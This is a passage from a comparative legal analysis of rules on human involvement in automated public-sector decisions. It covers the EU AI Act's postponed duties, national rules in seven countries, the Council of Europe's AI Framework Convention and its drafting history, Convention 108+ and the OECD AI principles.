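The duties in Articles 14, 26 and 27 were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The Council of the EU adopted an amending regulation on 29 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, and it entered into force on 27 July. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

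According to the regulation's recitals, the delay was needed because technical standards and the national authorities that are supposed to enforce the rules were not in place on time. Niestadt (2026) explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the Commission had wanted the start to depend on when standards became available, with the two dates as the latest possible start. The final version fixes the dates. Business groups had asked for more time, while citizens and non-governmental organisations disputed the need for it.

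Systems already in use follow a separate timetable. In general, a high-risk system that was on the market before the new start date stays outside the Act until its design changes significantly. But for systems intended for public authorities, providers and the agencies that use them must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists December 2027 and August 2030 as separate deadlines. The later date was already in the original *Article 111*, so the amendment postponed the start of the duties without giving agencies more time for their old systems.

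Under the amended recitals, the grace period applies to a type and model, so it also covers new copies of a model that was lawfully on the market before the deadline. A city could apparently buy a copy of a 2026 benefits system in 2029 and not adapt it until August 2030. Components of the EU's own large border and security databases have until 31 December 2030 to comply if they were in service before 2 August 2027, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

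The right to an explanation in Article 86 formally already applies, because it is outside the part of the Act that legislators postponed. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the start date as 2 August 2026, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* confirms that the delay is limited to Chapter III. An agency could still argue that it has nothing to explain, because the article that classifies systems as high-risk is in the postponed chapter. That argument is not conclusive, since Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III. The agency has a better argument for systems that were already in use, because the transitional rule exempts them from the whole Act, apart from its prohibitions, until their design changes or until August 2030.

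### When may a machine decide alone?

Germany, France and Finland all allow some solely automated decisions, using the exception in Article 22 for decisions that national law authorises. Under Germany's general rule, section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, software has been able to issue a decision without an official since 2017 if a legal provision permits this and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. An authority has discretion when the law lets it choose between outcomes, for example by providing that it "may" grant a permit. It has a margin of assessment when courts largely defer to its judgement, as they do with examination marks.

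Whether the German rule permits automation depends on the legal provision the authority is applying, and the rule excludes less than it first appears to. A vague word in a statute does not by itself prevent automation if courts can fully review how the authority interpreted it. Tax and social security, which produce most of the state's mass decisions, have their own rules in the Fiscal Code and Book Ten of the Social Code. Both permit fully automated decisions unless something in the case gives a reason for an official to handle it, and neither expressly repeats the general rule's exclusion of discretionary decisions. A fluctuating illness would be a good reason to involve an official, but someone would first have to notice it.

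French law restricts fully automated decisions according to the data and algorithm used. In decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018, the Constitutional Council, which reviews statutes before they take effect, upheld a law that allowed authorities to base individual decisions solely on an algorithm. The Council relied on several safeguards in the law. These included bans on such decisions when the processing involves sensitive data, such as hospital records, or when the authority cannot disclose the algorithm's main characteristics without revealing a legally protected secret.

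The Council then concluded that the authority must have enough control over the algorithm to explain to a person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how the algorithm processed their case. An algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation therefore cannot be the sole basis of a decision. An authority may still use a machine-learning model that it trained, tested and then froze, at least if it can explain the result, and it may use self-learning software to advise an official.

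Finland's rules, in force since May 2023, limit which matters an authority may automate and how the software may work. In 2019, the Deputy Parliamentary Ombudsman, who supervises the legality of official action, found that the tax administration, which had automated decisions on a large scale, lacked an adequate legal basis for doing so. Parliament then added a chapter on automated decisions to the Administrative Procedure Act. An authority may automate a matter if nothing in it requires case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already considered the parts that do. The software must follow rules that people wrote in advance from the applicable law, which excludes a model that derives its own criteria from past cases.

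Under the Finnish approach, an official could assess how far the illness limits the claimant, and software could then calculate the payment and issue the decision. In the Commission's migration examples, a simple rule-based engine is not an AI system, so Finland's automated decisions may fall largely outside the AI Act. However, the list of technologies in the 2026 amendment does include expert systems.

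The United Kingdom started from the GDPR but has moved away from it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. A controller may now generally automate significant decisions if it provides safeguards. Data protection law no longer requires a separate law authorising the automation, though an authority still needs the legal power to make the decision. The old restriction now applies mainly to sensitive data. A council could automate parking permits fairly freely, but an authority that uses software to decide disability claims from medical records needs either the claimant's explicit consent or both a legal basis and a substantial public interest.

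Part of the legal basis for automated decisions on British benefits is older than the GDPR. Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make a decision if an officer is responsible for its operation, so it required oversight long before the AI Act used the term. The 2025 Act defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement, and ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful. They could use that power to require more time on each file or to accept a quick signature as enough.

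In Canada, whether a person must make the decision depends on how serious its effects are. The federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which has applied since 2019, requires a department to complete a questionnaire called an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it puts a system into production. The answers place the system on one of four levels, ranging from minor, brief and easily reversed effects at level I to severe and irreversible effects at level IV. Software may decide alone at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV. The directive also covers software that only supports an official, so a department must complete the assessment even if an official signs off on each decision.

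For a claimant, this seems the most sensible of the tests, because losing a disability benefit is just as serious when the statute is precise. Its weakness is that the department fills in the questionnaire about its own system. If the department rates a refusal as moderate and reversible because the claimant can appeal, the system may stay at level II, even if the claimant loses their home while waiting.

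In the United States, the rules in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, also depend on the effects of a decision. An AI system is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal, material, binding or significant effects on someone's rights or safety. Federal agencies must test such systems before use, assess their effects, monitor them, train the people who operate them and ensure human oversight and accountability. The memorandum contains no general rule that an official must make the final decision. It does not apply to state governments, so it does not cover the tool that Nevada's referees use.

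In China, a public authority can automate a decision until the person affected refuses, as under the EU's 1995 Directive. Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, covers automated decisions with a major influence on someone's rights and interests. The person may demand an explanation and may refuse to accept a decision made solely by automated means. The law applies to state organs, subject to some special provisions.

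Chinese law is stricter when a machine supplies the evidence for a punishment. Article 41 of the Administrative Penalty Law, as revised in 2021, governs traffic cameras and similar monitoring equipment. The authority must have the equipment legally and technically reviewed, mark it clearly and publish its location. It must then check that each record is true, clear, complete and accurate, and may not use an unchecked record as evidence. This check resembles a requirement that a human make the decision in a narrow class of adverse cases, although it concerns the quality of the record more than whether the driver should be punished.

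### Who looks at the decision again?

French law has the clearest rule on review. A person can challenge an automated decision before the authority, which may not rely solely on the algorithm to decide the challenge. In Finland, people can request a corrected decision free of charge, and an official must decide the request. The Finnish authority can omit this remedy if it has granted everything the person asked for, which is sensible because officials then don't have to review cases in which nobody has a complaint.

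Germany relies more on its ordinary remedies. Section 35a does not specify a reviewer, so a person contesting a decision files an administrative objection, where one is available, or goes to court. German tax law also provides an unusual way to reach an official earlier. Taxpayers can use a field in the electronic return to explain why a person should look at their case, and using it counts as a reason for an official to handle the return. This gives them something close to a right to opt out of automated handling in advance. The tax office's risk-management system must also select a sufficient number of returns at random for officials to examine in full, which may uncover errors that no taxpayer would report.

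In the United Kingdom, the controller must tell the person about a significant automated decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Canada's directive requires departments to tell clients how they can challenge a decision, but leaves the form of the challenge to other laws. The American memorandum provides for timely human review and a chance to appeal, but only where appropriate. China's right to refuse implies that a person takes over, though Article 24 does not specify how quickly this must happen or what the official must examine.

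### What happens on breach?

A rule can strictly require a human to decide yet carry only mild consequences if none does. France imposes the most immediate consequence. Since July 2020, a solely automated decision has been void if it does not mention the algorithm, which a claimant can easily prove by producing the letter. In Germany, a court can annul a decision that software issued without legal authority. But the Administrative Procedure Act bars annulment for certain procedural errors that obviously did not affect the result, and an agency might argue that the lack of an official was such an error.

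Fines are less dependable because the AI Act lets each member state decide how far its public authorities can be fined (*Chapter XII*, artificialintelligenceact.eu), as does the GDPR. Finland's 2018 Data Protection Act exempted public authorities from fines. Finland relies more on the personal responsibility of officials, and its 2023 reform requires each authority to document who is responsible for an automated procedure. The British regulator can fine public bodies up to £17.5 million, but since 2022 it has generally preferred to reprimand them, because a fine takes money from the service that the complainant uses.

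In Canada and the United States, the government mostly polices itself. Canada's Treasury Board, the committee of ministers that manages the federal administration, can take action against a department that ignores the directive. American agencies had until April 2026 to apply the minimum practices to high-impact systems and must stop using any system that does not comply. However, an agency's own chief AI officer can waive a practice. In both countries, an affected person would normally have to sue under general administrative law. China's law directs a higher body to order a state organ to correct its conduct and provides for disciplining the officials responsible.

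In early 2026, the main national rules compared as follows.

| Country | When software may decide alone | Human review | Main consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | A law permits it and there is no discretion or margin of assessment; looser rules for tax and social security | Ordinary objection or court action | Court can annul the decision |
| France | No sensitive data; the authority controls and can explain the algorithm | Authority must reconsider without relying solely on the algorithm | Decision void if it does not mention the algorithm |
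| Finland | No case-by-case consideration left to do; people wrote the rules | Free request, which an official decides | Correction on appeal; officials' personal responsibility |
| United Kingdom | Generally, with safeguards; stricter for sensitive data | On request | Regulator's order, reprimand or fine |
| Canada (federal) | Impact levels I and II | Existing remedies; a person makes the final decision at levels III and IV | Action within government; judicial review |
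| United States (federal) | No general ban; extra duties for high-impact systems | Where appropriate | Agency must stop using the system, unless it grants a waiver |
| China | Until the person refuses, if the decision has a major influence on them | Implied by the right to refuse | Order to correct; discipline for officials |

### Common ground, and the direction since 2023

These governments agree on little about whether the first decision can be fully automated. A solely automated refusal based on medical records would be unlawful in France, possible under conditions in the United Kingdom, and dependent on a department's own rating in Canada. They agree more on what should happen afterwards. In all seven countries, someone who objects to a serious automated decision can usually reach a person, whether through a special right, an ordinary appeal or a lawsuit. Argentina, Bahrain, South Africa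 and Uganda are among the other states that have adopted less specific rules on human involvement, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025).

The shared minimum is therefore close to review on request, which took 12,000 staff hours a year in the earlier example. A French agency that uses health data needs an official in every case, which took 300,000 hours in that example. An agreement on this shared minimum would leave almost all of that difference in place.

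Since 2023, governments have both loosened and tightened their rules. Finland authorised, but also limited, practices that had lacked a clear legal basis. Canada amended its directive in 2023 and 2025 and kept the requirement for a person at the two highest levels. The general rules in Germany, France and China date from before 2023. The United Kingdom has clearly loosened its rules, because most automated decisions that do not use sensitive data no longer need one of Article 22's exceptions. Its government has to consider how far it can go without endangering the EU's adequacy decision, which lets personal data flow freely from the EU.

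The United States tightened its rules in 2024 and loosened them in 2025. Memorandum M-24-10, issued in March 2024, required agencies to notify people harmed by an AI-assisted decision and, where practicable, to let them opt out in favour of a human. Its 2025 replacement dropped both requirements but kept those for human oversight and appeals.

The EU adopted stricter rules in 2024 and then delayed them. The 2026 amendment did not weaken Article 14 or Article 26, but it softened a more general duty on staff knowledge. The original Act required agencies and companies to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy" among their staff, while the amended version requires them to take measures to support it. The people who oversee a high-risk system will still need training under Article 26 from December 2027.

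There is little sign that competition between governments contributed to this delay, or that any government wanted to drop human decisions because a neighbouring state was deciding claims faster. The reasons given in the recitals are missing standards and implementation costs. Niestadt's account of the debate about competitiveness concerns European companies and their rivals, and the Commission estimated that the later dates would save businesses between 68 and 204 million euros.

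## What does the Council of Europe's AI treaty oblige governments to do?

National rules have little in common beyond letting people reach a person after an automated decision, and EU law binds few countries outside the Union. The broadest attempt at a binding common rule comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation in Strasbourg. It is separate from the EU, and its 46 member states include the United Kingdom, Norway, Türkiye and Ukraine. Its Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, adopted a treaty on AI, known as the Framework Convention, on 17 May 2024. Governments began signing it in Vilnius on 5 September 2024.

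The treaty (Council of Europe, 2024, Treaty Series No. 225) requires governments to document how authorities use AI, manage the risks, and give people a way to contest decisions that affect their human rights. It does not give anyone a right to a human decision. An early draft included a right to human review, but this was dropped during the negotiations in 2023. The treaty is not yet in force.

### Full duties for public authorities, a choice for companies

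Under Article 3, each party must apply the treaty to the AI activities of public authorities and of private actors working on their behalf. The treaty therefore still applies when a city hires a company to run its housing-benefit system. The treaty's Explanatory Report (Council of Europe, 2024) defines public authorities to include public bodies at every level, from a municipality to a supranational institution, and private persons who exercise official powers.

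For all other private actors, a party must address the risks but may choose how. It must declare whether it will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to companies or take "other appropriate measures", which can be voluntary. The Dutch government's treaty record, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (Overheid.nl), reproduces three such declarations. Norway will apply the full obligations to companies, Ukraine will take other measures, and the EU will rely on its AI Act.

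Even for public authorities, the obligations leave governments a lot of discretion over how to comply. Most articles require a party to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a government that considers its present laws sufficient may keep them. According to the Explanatory Report, the measures can also be administrative guidance or internal circulars with no legal force. One government might comply through a statute that requires an official to be involved in every refusal, and another through a circular on how to test software.

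Article 33 also lets federal states limit their obligations by reservation to fit their constitutional division of powers, as long as the treaty applies to the central government. The United States has signed the treaty, but if it ratified with this reservation, Nevada's tool for unemployment claims could remain outside it. The federal government would only have to inform Nevada of the relevant provisions and encourage it to act on them.

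### An automated refusal under the treaty

The treaty applies only to AI systems, which Article 2 defines as machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The drafters took this definition from the OECD and contrasted it with simpler software that carries out rules written entirely by people. Finland's automated decisions must follow such rules, so they are probably outside the treaty. If rule-based software refused disability benefit to the claimant with multiple sclerosis and no official looked at the file, the claimant might be just as badly off as if an AI system had refused it, but would have to rely on other law.

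The system must also have the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The Explanatory Report mentions that using AI to distribute welfare benefits could lead to human rights violations. The drafters did not intend to create new human rights. The treaty applies the rights that each party already recognises, which differ between parties. In Europe, the European Convention on Human Rights protects many benefit entitlements as property and gives claimants access to a court in most benefit disputes. The United States is not a party to that convention and has never ratified the UN covenant on economic and social rights, so an American claimant would depend mainly on domestic law.

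Article 14, on remedies, is the most useful article for the claimant. The authorities must document relevant information about systems that could significantly affect human rights. Where appropriate, they must also give it to the people affected, in enough detail for them to contest the decision. The claimant must have an effective way to complain to a competent authority. Under the Explanatory Report, a remedy must be able to put the situation right, so a complaints office that can only express regret would not be enough.

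Article 14 covers decisions "made or substantially informed by" an AI system, which makes it broader in this respect than Article 22 of the GDPR. An official's signature therefore does not remove the duty to inform the claimant. An agency whose officials follow an AI system's score almost every time would find it hard to argue that the score did not substantially inform their refusals. But the Explanatory Report leaves each party to define "substantially informed" and to decide when a system's effect on human rights is significant, so a government could set either threshold high.

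Article 14 also provides remedies for violations of human rights, which are only a small part of what goes wrong in a benefits office. If the software gives too little weight to a doctor's letter, the resulting decision may misapply benefit law without violating any human right. The claimant would then need an ordinary appeal, and the treaty adds little to the appeals that national law already provides.

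Article 15 requires parties to ensure that the claimant has "effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights" if the system significantly affects the enjoyment of human rights, but only in accordance with the law that already applies. Its second paragraph requires parties to try to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system rather than a human. The Explanatory Report gives chatbots on government websites as an example. The paragraph concerns direct interaction, so it probably would not require a government to disclose in a refusal letter that software had decided the claim.

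The more general principles would affect how the agency sets up its system. Article 7 requires governments to take measures to respect human dignity and individual autonomy, and the drafters explained that AI should not reduce people to "mere data points". A similar worry led to a right in the 1995 Directive that individuals could invoke, whereas Article 7 requires only measures.

Article 8 requires adequate transparency and oversight, but oversight can take many forms. The Explanatory Report lists options including audits, ethical guidelines, codes of practice, regulators and public consultations, and only encourages parties to include human oversight. It also suggests that an explanation could be a list of the factors a system uses. Such a list might tell the claimant that the software uses medical letters, but not why it gave the letter in their case no weight. The GDPR's right to an explanation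 would cover that reason.

Article 9, on accountability, requires clear lines of responsibility. The drafters wanted decisions to be traceable to "specific individuals or entities", so an agency as a whole can be responsible. No official has to put their name to a refusal or feel the pressure of having to justify it.

Article 16 might help this claimant more than any right to complain. It requires each party to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks of AI systems, to monitor their effects and, where appropriate, to test them before first use. Where appropriate, these measures should also consider the views of people whose rights are at stake, and Article 18 requires parties to take due account of the specific needs of people with disabilities. An agency that consulted a patients' organisation would probably learn, before its software refused anyone, that some illnesses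 fluctuate. But a party may satisfy Article 16 by sorting AI systems into risk classes in its legislation, without requiring each agency to assess its own.

A government could therefore comply with the treaty while letting software refuse all 40,000 unsuccessful claims in the earlier example, provided that it documented and tested the system, told claimants enough to contest a refusal and gave them somewhere to complain. Another government could also comply by having an official decide every claim, since Article 22 expressly permits wider protection, though its costs would be very different.

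### How the right to human review disappeared

An expert committee that prepared the ground for the negotiations wanted much more. Its final paper, of December 2021, recommended that the treaty include, as a minimum for the public sector, a mandatory right to human review of decisions that AI takes or informs. It also recommended that public authorities be required to organise adequate review (Amoroso, 2025, *Is There a Human Oversight Requirement in the AI Framework Convention?*).

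The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dated 6 January, included the first part of this recommendation. Article 20 would have given people a "right to human review" of decisions that affected their human rights and were taken or substantially informed by an AI system. States could have restricted the right only by law, and only where necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. Under a separate paragraph, people could in suitable cases have chosen to deal with a human, either alongside the AI system or in its place.

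The Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dated 7 July, no longer included the right to review but kept the option of dealing with a human. The draft of 18 December (Council of Europe, 2023) dropped that option too. Under that draft, parties would only have recognised "the importance of human review" in an introductory phrase, which negotiators removed from the final text.

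| Text | Human review of decisions | Contact with a human |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | A right, if AI takes or substantially informs the decision | Option of a human, where appropriate |
| July 2023 | No mention; general "guarantees, safeguards and rights" | Option of a human, where appropriate |
| December 2023 | Importance recognised, but no right | Notice that one is dealing with AI |
| Final treaty, 2024 | No mention | Notice that one is dealing with AI, as appropriate |

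The drafts show that the committee's chair proposed a right to human review and that the negotiating states never accepted it. The chair prepared the January draft as a basis for negotiation. In the July draft, an asterisk marks the article on procedural safeguards as a proposal that the committee had not yet discussed.

The January wording, the strongest published draft of 2023, would also have left governments free to automate nearly all first decisions, because a right to have a decision reviewed is most naturally a right to review on request. Reviewing decisions on request takes far less staff time than having an official decide every case. The wording's main advantage was that it also covered decisions in which an official had relied heavily on software.

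Other provisions also changed during the year. The July and December drafts required parties to create mechanisms for a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that are incompatible with human rights. The final Article 16 only requires each party to assess whether it needs a moratorium, a ban or some other measure for uses that the party itself considers incompatible. But the right to complain to an authority, which was still in square brackets in December to mark it as unsettled, is now an unqualified part of Article 14. Stoyanova concludes from the negotiation documents, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, that the level of protection fell overall.

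No public record shows who objected to human review, because the drafting group met in private. Amoroso cites press reports that states outside the Council of Europe insisted on weaker wording, above all the United States, which reportedly opposed any binding language on human involvement. Critics saw the weaker wording as a concession to attract signatures from the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. That explanation is plausible, since all four later signed, but it relies on unnamed sources, and European governments may have shared the objections and let the United States voice them.

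Some of the criticism came from within the organisation. In March 2024, as the negotiations were ending, the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights called for an explicit right to human review of automated decisions. In April, the Parliamentary Assembly, made up of national parliamentarians, received a report on the final draft by one of its members, Ævarsdóttir (2024), *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy*. The report welcomed the completion of the text, but the Assembly unanimously asked the Committee of Ministers to put human review back into Article 15. The ministers adopted the treaty a month later without that change.

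In a July 2023 statement published by the Swiss group Digitale Gesellschaft (2023), civil society organisations urged the treaty's negotiators not to turn established rights into mere "principles". A principle that each state implements "in a manner appropriate to its domestic legal system" gives a court much less to enforce than a right does when someone brings a claim.

The negotiators defended the treaty's general terms as necessary for very different legal systems. They wrote in the Explanatory Report that they had deliberately kept the principles broad so that parties could apply them flexibly as circumstances changed. They also considered governments best placed to make regulatory choices for their own countries, which already had human rights laws and courts. Marija Pejčinović Burić, then Secretary General of the Council of Europe, argued that the text struck the right balance because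 governments, experts, industry and civil society had all contributed to it.

This defence is reasonable for risk management, where a small state and a large one may well need different arrangements, but it is less convincing for human review. The negotiators agreed on fairly specific duties to document systems and inform people, and a right to ask for a human reviewer is no harder to fit into different legal systems than those duties. The comparison of seven countries suggests that most already offer something close to it. The better argument for the compromise is the political one that a weaker treaty signed by the United States might have been more useful than a stronger one confined to Europe.

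### Could human rights law require human review anyway?

The treaty's Explanatory Report mentions human review in its commentary on Article 15. Where an AI system makes or substantially informs decisions that affect human rights, the procedural guarantees "should, for instance, include human oversight", such as human review before or after the decision. Where appropriate, the people responsible for this oversight should have the necessary competence, training and authority. These conditions are close to the test in the EU guidelines on automated decisions, but the commentary does not require reviewers to consider all the relevant data.

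Amoroso, an international lawyer at the University of Cagliari, examines how much legal weight this passage carries. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an explanatory report can count as part of a treaty's context if the parties accepted it as such. This report's drafters ruled that out by stating that it is not an authoritative interpretation. A court could still consult it where the treaty is ambiguous, and "effective procedural guarantees" is vague. But the words "should" and "for instance" mark the passage as a recommended example, and Amoroso accepts that it does not create an obligation.

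Amoroso then argues that the obligation to provide human oversight exists outside the treaty's text. The European Court of Human Rights has long held that states must take effective measures against foreseeable risks to human rights, such as those from dangerous industrial activities. AI systems make unpredictable errors, and humans fail in different ways, so a person can catch mistakes that the machine cannot detect. Amoroso concludes that a state that lets AI decide about people's rights must provide human oversight, because no technical safeguard can currently replace human judgement.

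The argument depends on human reviewers being irreplaceable, a factual claim that could stop being true. Part of the argument is that AI systems do not understand their inputs or the consequences of their decisions. A government could reply that a second AI system, which reads the whole file and looks for missed evidence, now finds more errors than an official with five minutes per case. The government would have to show this for its own cases, but a duty to reduce risks would seem to allow it to try.

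Amoroso's argument also faces a legal difficulty. The Explanatory Report describes a state's duty to bring its law into line with its human rights commitments as an obligation of result, which leaves the state to choose the means, including human oversight. The drafting history makes it even harder to argue that oversight is a fixed requirement, because the negotiators considered that requirement and left it out. The argument would be strongest against a government that automated refusals and provided no effective way to correct them. A government with a good appeals system could probably meet its obligations without involving an official in every case.

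### National security and defence

Article 3 contains two exclusions for security matters. The more complete one puts matters relating to national defence wholly outside the treaty. The drafters took this wording from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which keeps defence outside the organisation's work. The civil society statement published by Digitale Gesellschaft opposed any exemption for defence or national security, but the statute left negotiators little freedom to agree on defence.

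The Council of Europe's founding statute does not exclude national security from its remit, so negotiators were free to decide how the treaty would cover it. A party need not apply the treaty to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", but it must still conduct them consistently with international law, including human rights law, and with respect for its democratic institutions. One option in the December draft would have allowed restrictions only where AI activities were *necessary* to protect *essential* security interests, but the final article omits both words.

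According to the Explanatory Report, the national security exclusion applies only to the extent that an activity actually relates to national security. The treaty still covers ordinary police work, and it covers a system with both security and civilian uses when an authority uses it for the civilian one. A benefits agency could hardly claim the exclusion for refusing someone disability benefits. An immigration authority that rejects a citizenship application because of a security service's risk score has a much better chance, and the applicant may never learn enough about the score to dispute the claim. The treaty has no procedure for testing whether national security is involved when a government says it is.

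The treaty also does not cover research on a system until the system is available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights. An agency could probably test new software on last year's closed files without being covered, but the treaty would apply if the agency used the results to stop real payments.

### Reports to other governments, but no court

The treaty relies on governments to monitor one another. Their representatives will meet as the Conference of the Parties, which can discuss problems, recommend how to interpret the treaty and propose amendments. The Conference meets when necessary, or when the Committee of Ministers or a majority of the parties requests a meeting. Each party must report within two years of joining, and periodically afterwards, on what it has done to apply the treaty to public authorities and private actors.

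The Conference decides the format of the reports, so it could ask governments how many refusals are issued by software alone and how often a reviewer changes one. That would reveal much about how authorities use AI, even without a duty to involve humans. However, the Conference must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus, so one reluctant government could insist on a shorter form.

Each party must have one or more independent and impartial domestic bodies with the powers, expertise and resources to oversee compliance. This is probably the most practical part of the system because, unlike a meeting of diplomats, a data protection authority or ombudsman can inspect an agency. But Article 26 refers to the treaty's obligations "as given effect by the Parties", so if a government has implemented Article 8 through a circular on testing, its oversight body will mainly check whether agencies test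 their software.

The treaty has no court of its own. States that disagree about it must negotiate or find another peaceful solution, and individuals cannot complain to the Conference. A claimant in a Council of Europe member state can go to the European Court of Human Rights after exhausting national remedies, but would have to prove a breach of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges might use the AI treaty to help interpret that convention. A claimant in Canada or Japan could not go to that court.

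Amending the treaty to restore human review would be difficult, since an amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it. Governments that want a stricter rule could more easily agree among themselves to keep human officials making certain decisions. The preamble leaves room for further instruments on specific issues, and Article 27 allows two or more parties to apply their own agreement on the same subject if it is consistent with the treaty's purpose.

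The drafters did not present the treaty as a way to stop states from undercutting each other. The Explanatory Report notes that it does not expressly regulate the economic and market aspects of AI. A party that automates cheaply has no obligation under the treaty to one that doesn't. A government can also withdraw with a little more than three months' notice.

### One ratification out of five

Signing the treaty shows that a government intends to join, but the treaty binds a state only once the state has ratified it, or formally agreed to be bound, and the treaty is in force. As of 23 October 2026, the Dutch record on Overheid.nl listed 21 signatories and one ratification. The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

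The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three by Council of Europe member states. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member state. Its 27 members all belong to the Council of Europe, but none has signed individually. Under the proposed decision in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)265* (2025), the Union approved the treaty on its own behalf. The member-state ratifications still needed will therefore probably come from the 19 members outside the EU. Fifteen of these have signed, and Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye have not. The other signatories are Canada, Israel, Japan, Uruguay and the United States, whose present government is unlikely to pursue ratification.

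The treaty enters into force on the first day of the month following a three-month period after the last necessary ratification. Even if four more states had ratified it the day after the Dutch record's October date, the earliest possible start would have been 1 February 2027. Claims that it is already in force are wrong. Werner (2024) reported in an August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* that the United Kingdom, France and Norway had ratified the treaty and that it would start on 1 November 2025. The official record shows no ratification by the United Kingdom or Norway and does not list France as a signatory.

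Switzerland shows why ratification can take so long. Its government, the Federal Council, decided in February 2025 to join the treaty and signed it the following month. It also asked the justice ministry to draft the necessary changes to Swiss law for public consultation by the end of 2026. Parliament then has to pass the changes, and citizens can demand a referendum. Swiss ratification is probably some years away, although Switzerland supports the treaty and a Swiss diplomat, Thomas Schneider, chaired the negotiations.

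### The older treaty with a stronger rule

Another Council of Europe treaty, the 1981 data protection convention known as Convention 108, comes closer to requiring human decision-makers. It has 55 parties, including countries outside Europe such as Argentina, Mauritius and Senegal. In 2018 governments agreed a protocol to modernise it, and the amended version is known as Convention 108+.

Unlike the Framework Convention, Convention 108+ gives every individual a right, under Article 9, not to be subject to a decision that significantly affects them and rests solely on automated processing "without having his or her views taken into consideration". People may also ask for the reasoning behind data processing when an authority applies the results to them. The treaty covers both AI and simple rule-based software, provided they process personal data.

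The right in Article 9 does not apply if a law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards, the same exception that public authorities use under Article 22 of the GDPR. It covers only solely automated decisions, whereas the Framework Convention's duty to inform people also applies when an official relies on a score. Article 9 requires someone to consider the person's views but does not specify that this must be a human. There was little need to specify it in 2018, but a language model can now read a claimant's letter about good and bad days and adjust its recommendation, and an agency might argue that this takes the claimant's views into consideration.

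A court would have good reason to reject that argument, because the provision exists to protect people from purely automated decisions. It could also draw on the protocol's explanatory report, which emphasises a meaningful opportunity to challenge the decision. As Amoroso notes, the Committee of Ministers expressly endorsed that report, so it forms part of the context for interpreting the convention. The AI treaty's explanatory report does not have that status.

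Unlike the AI treaty, Convention 108+ also covers national security and defence. States may make exceptions to Article 9 for these purposes, but only by a law that respects the essence of fundamental rights and is necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. A committee of the parties would evaluate whether each state's measures are effective, which is stricter than self-reporting by governments.

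This treaty isn't in force either. The protocol originally needed ratification by every party to Convention 108, but since October 2023 it has needed only 38 ratifications to take effect among the states that have ratified it. By 2025 a little over 30 had done so. Those that hadn't included several EU members, such as Denmark, whose authorities already have to follow the very similar rule in the GDPR.

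## What do the OECD principles and other non-binding commitments add?

Few states have ratified the AI treaty, but many have accepted soft law, meaning international commitments that are not legally binding. The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy democracies, adopted the first such text on AI in May 2019. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, followed in 2021 with one that China also accepted. Neither text gives the claimant with multiple sclerosis a right to enforce in court, but UNESCO's goes further on human decisions than the Framework Convention does.

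### From "human determination" to "human agency and oversight"

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) sets out five principles, usually called the OECD AI Principles, and five recommendations for national policy. Under the second principle, on human rights and democratic values, "AI actors" should put in place safeguards, "such as capacity for human determination", that suit the context and the state of the art. An AI actor is anyone with an active role in developing or running an AI system, so the term includes a benefits agency that uses one.

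In May 2024 ministers replaced "human determination" with "human agency and oversight". They added that the safeguards should address misuse and uses outside a system's intended purpose. The new phrase was already the heading of the first requirement in ethics guidelines that an EU expert group published in 2019. In its summary of the 2024 changes, the OECD mentions the added risks but not the change in wording.

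The 2019 OECD principles called for safeguards "such as capacity for human determination". To determine a claim is to decide it, so a lawyer could have argued that this meant keeping someone able to decide the individual case. The 2024 revision refers instead to "human agency and oversight", and an agency can provide oversight by having a few officials watch error rates. But even the 2019 wording was weak, because "such as" makes human involvement one example of a safeguard, and an agency can have the capacity to involve a person without ever using it.

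Two other passages matter to a claimant. Under the principle on safety, it should be possible to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. In the OECD's summary, this happens "by human interaction", but those words are not in the principle itself. Until 2024, under the principle on transparency, people should have been able to challenge an outcome using plain information about the factors and logic behind it. They should still get enough information to challenge it, but the plain account of factors and logic is now due only "where feasible and useful".

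### What a government promises by adhering

By 2025, 48 countries and the EU had adhered to the OECD principles, according to the OECD's *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI*. They include all the OECD's members and some other states, such as Brazil and Singapore, but not China. An OECD Recommendation is a political commitment, and other governments expect an adherent to do its best to implement it. There is no deadline, and each government chooses its own measures.

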